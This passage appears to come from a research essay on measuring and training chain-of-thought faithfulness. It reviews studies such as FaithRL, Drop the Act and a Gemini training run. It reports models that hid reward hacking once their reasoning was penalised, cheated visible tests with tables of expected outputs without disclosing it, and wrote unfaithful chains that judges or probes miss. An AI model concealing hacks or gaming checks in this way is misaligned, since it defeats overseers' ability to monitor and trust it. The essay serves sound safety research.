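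The researchers describe this as a temporary phase of unfaithfulness, but the gap is the share of all answers that are correct and have unfaithful reasoning, so it has to start near zero when the model rarely answers correctly. Suppose accuracy rises from 2% to 40% to 95% while the unfaithfulness rate among correct answers falls from 90% to 50% to 3%. The gap rises from 1.8 points to 20, then falls to 2.9, even though the reasoning behind correct answers improves at every stage. On the sorting task, the researchers also gave partial credit for answers but not for the combination of chain and answer, which would widen the gap further.

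### Which findings agree

The studies that match most closely are those that judged the steps behind correct answers in mathematics. Wen and colleagues and Ye and colleagues found fewer flawed chains after RLVR, while Ding and colleagues found about the same share. Uesato's annotators found more flawed answers after reinforcement learning than after SFT, but they compared two ways of training a model rather than one model before and after RLVR.

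The dependence results are consistent when compared on similar tasks. Yu and colleagues also found that the chains improved on hard mathematics, where Qwen2.5-3B had to learn to work things out. They found decay mainly on tasks that the model could learn to answer directly, and Zhao and colleagues found it on similar visual questions. Their criteria differ, but in both cases of decay the model could earn the reward without using its chain.

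In experiments with hints, Anthropic and Xiong et al. both found that most of the improvement came early in training. Dhoot found that concealment barely changed between DPO and RLVR in Olmo 3, which is consistent with those results because the model had already been through two stages of training on reasoning. The reward-hacking experiments belong in a separate group because the training rewarded the behaviour that the chains of thought didn't mention.

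Only the validity results, including the drift in the vision model, can be expressed as shares of correct answers. The studies of dependence and disclosure also counted wrong answers, or counted only answers that followed a hint or cheated a test. Researchers with saved checkpoints could fill this gap by removing the reasoning chains from only the correct answers and averaging the results over a fixed set of questions.

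## What does the rate mean once a model has been trained to lower it?

Researchers have raised CIR, SR and the consistency between chains and answers by adding these measures to the reward. But when a judge's verdicts affect the reward, a model can increase its reward either by reasoning more faithfully or by writing unfaithful chains that the judge misses.

Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, 30 of them with unfaithful chains. The judge flags 24 of those 30 and wrongly flags seven of the 70 faithful chains, so the measured rate is 31%. The developer then withholds the reward from flagged answers until the model stops producing chains of the flagged kinds. If nothing else changes, 63 faithful and six unfaithful chains remain. The true rate has fallen from 30% to 8.7%, but the measured rate has fallen to zero. Because the judge caught 80% of unfaithful chains before training and catches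 none of the remaining ones, correcting the measured rate with the old error rates would give an estimated rate of −14%.

That is a fairly good outcome. If the model instead learns new ways to write unfaithful chains that pass, the true rate could stay at 30% or rise while the measured rate falls to zero.

### When the penalty falls on the admission

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example of the bad outcome, a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

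Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have thought hacking had dropped by more than half.

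These are shares of hacks, not of correct answers, but penalising admissions could affect ordinary correct answers in the same way. If a developer penalises chains that mention the note in the triangle problem, the model can avoid the penalty by copying the 30 without mentioning the note. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

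### New questions and new judges

One way to check whether an improvement is real is to test the model on questions unlike those in training. *FaithRL* did this after training models on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Some of the questions can't be answered from the documents supplied, and the model should decline to answer those.

During training, a verifier (Llama-3.3-70B) checks whether each sentence of the reasoning chain is supported by the facts needed for the answer. If a response scores above its group's average, only the supported sentences get credit, and if it scores below, only the unsupported ones get a penalty. A lucky guess therefore no longer reinforces the unsupported steps that came before it.

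The reward also discourages guessing. A correct answer adds the share of questions that the model originally got wrong, and a wrong answer subtracts the share that it originally got right. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, and needlessly declined the rest. There, a correct answer would add 0.163 and a wrong one would subtract 0.592. Declining an answerable question scores zero, so guessing raises the expected reward only if the model has at least a 78% chance of being right.

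The share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary RLVR produced no meaningful improvement. This measurement uses the training criterion and includes both right and wrong answers. For the test on new questions, a language model compared each sentence with a reference solution to a mathematics problem. The last three rows below are calculated from the published counts.

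| | GSM8K, ordinary RLVR | GSM8K, *FaithRL* | MATH500, ordinary RLVR | MATH500, *FaithRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 86.9% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| Supported share of the steps in correct answers | 72.7% | 79.5% | 55.0% | 64.2% |
| Supported steps in correct answers, as a share of all steps | 52.3% | 68.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Steps per correct answer | 4.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

*FaithRL* describes the rise from 52.3% to 68.3% as improved faithfulness within correct answers. But that figure is a share of all steps, so it rises with accuracy, as the joint rate does. Among steps in correct answers, the gain on GSM8K was 6.8 points.

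This smaller gain still suggests that the training carried over to mathematics. Some of the gain may come from shorter chains, if the model dropped remarks that matched nothing in the reference solution. The questions were new, but the criterion was nearly the same, so a recalled or copied answer would pass if its chain matched the reference solution.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, checked their method with new judges instead. They wanted to reduce the reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already settled. For a question x and a chain with steps y₁ to y_T, they define the commitment point as:

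c = min{t : F(x, y₁…y_t) = a*}

F is the answer the model gives when it has to stop after step t, and a* is the correct answer. The share of the chain that comes after this point is:

(T − c) / max(T − 1, 1)

In the ten-step triangle chain, the forced answer is first 30 at step 3, so the chain's score is 7/9, or 0.78. A chain that never leads to the correct answer gets 0 by convention.

Parekh and Goyal used forced answers from the original model to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts which steps come after the commitment point. They then froze the probe and a copy of the original model. During reinforcement learning, the frozen copy processes each new chain and the probe scores it. If r is the usual reward, p̄ the average score and τ the threshold, the new reward is:

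r × 1[p̄ < τ]

The last term is 1 if the score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The method also sets the advantage of a filtered response to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it directly.

A model can satisfy this criterion without relying on its reasoning. If it recalls the answer and writes a single step, T and c are both 1, which gives the best possible score of 0. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the visible steps caused the answer.

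Two models were trained with and without the filter. The table shows how much reasoning the probe flagged and how often a separate judge rated the unfiltered version's chain as having more padding for its length. If the judge saw no difference, it would pick the unfiltered version about half the time.

| Task | Flagged without filter | Flagged with filter | Judge found the unfiltered version more padded |
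|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.6% | 0% | 71% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 57% |
| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 72% |
| MMLU-Redux | 1.6% | 0.8% | 58% |

Both measures show that the filter helped, but they differ on where it helped most. On GSM8K, the judge found a clear difference, even though the probe had flagged only three of 500 chains before filtering. The probe found its largest improvement on LiveCodeBench, where the judge's preference was weakest, at 57%. If the judge compared all 131 test problems, a preference that small could easily be due to chance.

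Another judge, GPT-4.1, gave stronger support for the programming result. It applied a written standard of faithfulness to 100 chains from each version, without seeing the probe's scores, and rated 49% faithful without the filter and 73% with it. The filter also did more than shorten the chains. Penalising length instead produced shorter chains than the filter did, but the probe flagged 37.4% of them.

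They also tested whether the model had learned to evade the probe by forcing new answers from the trained model's chains. The probe separated padded from unpadded chains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. It had scored 0.928 on held-out data from the original model, so the later test may have been easier.

None of this shows how the filter changed the unfaithfulness rate on LiveCodeBench, because most of the answers there were wrong. Final accuracy was 21.4% without the filter and 18.3% with it. Parekh and Goyal did look at correct answers separately on GSM8K and MMLU-Redux, but the probe had flagged very few chains on either. They also trained each version only once.

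### Making the answer depend on the chain

Mendi and Bent rewarded dependence directly. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak or stay silent. The reward was:

r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here dep is 1 if cutting the chain short changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision therefore scores 1.3 when it depends on the full chain and 1 otherwise.

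This reward is the same whether a decision depends on the content of the reasoning or only on the presence of text. Before training, cutting the chain in half changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, the model chose to speak almost every time, so disrupting the chain pushed it towards speaking, regardless of what the chain contained. A model could earn the reward by becoming more sensitive to this disruption.

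A better measure of the content's effect is the difference between the two percentages, which was 12.6 points before training. Mendi and Bent ran each kind of training three times and measured this difference again:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | 4.6 | −7.0 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| Correct decisions plus bonus | 8.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

The average is 5.6 points higher with the bonus, but the three runs without it differ by up to 18 points, so the bonus may have made no difference. All six results are below the starting value.

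The explanations gave the right kind of reason for speaking in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after training for accuracy and 47.4% with the bonus. The increase makes the explanations more plausible, but doesn't show that the stated reasons influenced the model's decisions.

Mendi and Bent connect their result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. But they also report that the quantity they targeted didn't improve, so their result is better evidence that the reward was badly designed than that the model learned to exploit it. Yu and colleagues had more success with CIR. Rewarding it generally raised SR too, which gave them some evidence from a measure outside the reward.

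*Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the reward the same but changes how the model learns from it. In the most consistent of its four methods, called CoT Gradient, only the tokens in the chain contribute directly to weight updates. Two other methods block the direct connection from the prompt to the answer during weight updates. Training doesn't use a faithfulness judge, so the model can't learn to satisfy one.

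The researchers first trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four methods substantially increased mentions. But a chain counted as mentioning the guess if it contained the guessed number, so a chain that properly works out the answer counts whenever the guess is right.

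Better evidence comes from a further test, in which the researchers changed the guess in either the prompt or the chain and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods, changing the chain had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned the reward by passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by writing tables of the expected outputs. After ordinary training, they almost never disclosed this in their chains of thought, but with CoT Gradient they often did. They still cheated, and only about 32% of solutions passed the hidden tests.

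In the strictest check, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to the test questions. The model followed the hints about equally often with and without CoT Gradient. Explicit mentions of the hint became rarer during ordinary training but stayed stable with CoT Gradient. Implicit mentions reached about 90%, but if a chain again only had to contain the hinted number to count, it could qualify just by stating its answer. The explicit mentions are therefore more convincing, although they come from wrong answers.

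### What to keep out of training

A developer who trains a model on a faithfulness criterion should keep at least one other criterion, one judge and one set of questions out of training. The held-out criterion can detect reasoning that satisfies the training criterion without being more faithful, such as a single step attached to a recalled answer. The held-out judge can detect reasoning that exploits the training judge's blind spots. The held-out questions show whether the improvement extends beyond the kind of task used in training.

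The developer should then report the rate before and after training under both the trained and the held-out criterion. In Parekh and Goyal's programming result, the unfaithful share is 26.7% without the filter and 7.6% with it when measured by the probe, and 51% and 27% when judged by GPT-4.1. The levels differ because the two standards differ, but the share is lower with the filter under both.

If only the trained rate falls, the model may have learned only to satisfy the judge. It may instead have learned to write valid steps for answers it already knows, which lowers the rate under the validity criterion but leaves it unchanged under the dependence criterion. Human labels can help distinguish these cases, especially labels for chains that the trained judge passed.

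A held-out measure also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between models. Suppose they try ten versions of the reward, each producing a model with a true rate of 20%, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the ten measured rates will be about 17% on average. The developers should measure the chosen model again on fresh questions, preferably with a judge they didn't use to choose it.

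If only one criterion can stay out of training, I would choose disclosure. A better judge can later find invalid steps in saved chains that an earlier judge missed, but an influence that the model has learned to leave out is much harder to recover.
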